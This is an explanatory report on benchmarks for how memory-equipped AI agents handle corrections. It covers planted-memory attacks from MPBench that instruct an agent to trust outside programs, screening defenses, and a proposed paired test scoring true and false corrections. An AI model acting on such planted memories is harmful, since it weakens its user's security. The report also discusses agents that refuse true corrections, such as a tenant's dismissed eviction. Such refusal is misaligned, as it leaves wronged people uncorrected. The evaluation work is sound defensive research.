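U-Fuzz deliberately searches for failures, so the number it finds doesn't measure how often they occur, and Meng and colleagues' results can't confirm or contradict the percentages in HEAMS. The method is better suited to developers who want to fix problems before release. For example, it might show that a correction works for the question "Was Dana evicted?" but not for "Has Dana ever lost a home?"

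### Planted memories

HEAMS tests resistance to 360 planted memories from an existing benchmark, MPBench. This is the closest it comes to testing false corrections. Many of the memories are designed to weaken security, for example by instructing the agent to trust outside programs. Without protection, the agent using MilaMem resisted 40% of the 360 memories. It resisted 85% when another model screened records before storage, and 88.6% when that model also screened them on retrieval.

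The screening may work less well outside the benchmark, because the developers used examples from it when writing the screening instructions. In one of the six types of attack, the question repeated the planted instruction, so an agent could fail without using its memory.

A more serious problem for judging corrections is that the test contained no harmless records. A screen that blocked everything would have scored very well, even though it would have blocked Dana's court order along with the attacks.

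### Testing true and false corrections together

A better test would mix corrections that fix false records with corrections that would make true records false. The design below is an illustration that nobody has run.

A tester invents 200 tenants and gives a screening agent the record "evicted in 2023" for each. For 100 of them the record is false, and a simulated court register shows that the court dismissed the case. For the other 100 it is true, and the register shows a judgment against the tenant. All 200 send the same message saying that the court dismissed their case, with a case number. The agent can search the register, since otherwise it could only guess. For each tenant, the tester would:

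1. Ask what the agent has recorded about her and where it came from.
2. On a separate copy of the memory, ask whether she was evicted, what deposit she should pay and what she earns.
3. Send the correction and save the agent's reply.
4. Start a new conversation, ask the same things in different words, include a question that assumes the eviction happened, and have the agent draft a lease.
5. Add three months of other work, let the agent read the data company's list again, and repeat the questions.

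The tester could run a control copy in which the tenant writes about something else, to see which differences the correction caused. The tester should count a correction as accepted only if the agent's later answers and the lease reflect it, whatever the agent said in reply.

The main score is the gap in acceptance

G = s − f

where s is the share of true corrections the agent accepts and f is the share of false ones. An agent that accepts 90% of the true corrections and 60% of the false ones scores 30 points. One that accepts everything scores zero, and so does one that refuses everything. Medical statisticians rate diagnostic tests in the same way and call the result Youden's index.

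With 100 tenants in each group, the margin of error on a score of 30 is about 11 points, so the test would need more tenants to reliably distinguish an agent that scores 30 from one that scores 35.

Of the checks described earlier, Cochinescu's rule would score 29 points and ConsistencyGate about 28. The filters that required two independent sources would score below zero. The tests were too different to rank the methods, but none of the gaps is large.

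The tester should publish both rates as well as the gap, because agents with the same gap can behave very differently. An agent that accepts 30% of true corrections and no false ones scores 30 points, as does the agent that accepts 90% of true corrections and 60% of false ones. If accepting a false correction again does three times as much harm as accepting a true one does good, then with 100 requests of each kind the first agent does 30 units of good and no harm, while the second does 90 units of good and 180 of harm.

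*When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (Vinayaka, 2026) offers some evidence on how to weigh keeping outdated facts against removing true ones. The experiment tested software that removes records labelled as outdated, with errors deliberately added to the labels. At a 40% error rate, removing records still improved accuracy by 11 percentage points if the errors only caused the software to keep outdated facts. There was no clear improvement if the errors caused it to remove true facts needed to answer the question.

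This suggests that wrongly accepting a correction may reduce the accuracy of an agent's answers more than wrongly refusing one. But accuracy is a poor measure of harm to people. Dana may lose the flat if the landlord's agent refuses a true correction, while the landlord may get a tenant who does not pay if the agent accepts a false one. Giving both mistakes a single weight would hide that they harm different people.

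When someone asks for a correction, some agents will mark the record as disputed, stop using it and ask a person to decide. The tester should count these cases separately from accepted and refused corrections. Otherwise a careful agent could get the same score as one that ignores every request.

### Whom the tests leave out

The published tests deal almost entirely with users' own records. HEAMS and Bemula are also limited to chats, and Xie and colleagues point out that an agent with tools can leave information in logs or outside services even after forgetting it. None of the tests would show whether Dana could correct what her brother's assistant has recorded about her, and none includes a dossier that an organisation compiled from the web.

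A test for organisations has to include true corrections from people with no authority over the memory. Adding a few outsiders to the existing tests would not be enough, because an outsider's correction can look like an attack. HEAMS defines malicious content as content that comes from a source without authority over the memory and is written to steer the agent against its user's interests. The landlord is the screening agent's user, and Dana is an outsider who wants to change what the agent remembers. Software that rejected every change an outsider attempted could do very well on a security test and never accept her court order.

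Access is another obstacle. Anyone can open a ChatGPT account and test it, as Jarin and colleagues did, but outsiders cannot read a landlord's dossiers. American fair housing groups send pairs of similar applicants to the same landlord to detect discrimination. They could test correction in a similar way, using invented applicants and planted errors, but they would learn only who was offered the flat, not whether the agent had corrected the record or the landlord had overlooked the error. The company that supplies the agent could run the whole test on a copy of its own product.

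The simulated users also tend to make clear requests. A real tenant might write "that's wrong, it got thrown out" and not know the case number. If every invented tenant in the paired test gave the number, an agent could score 100 points and still refuse every real tenant who doesn't know it. Some of the true corrections should therefore come without a case number, and the tester should report separately how many of those the agent accepts.
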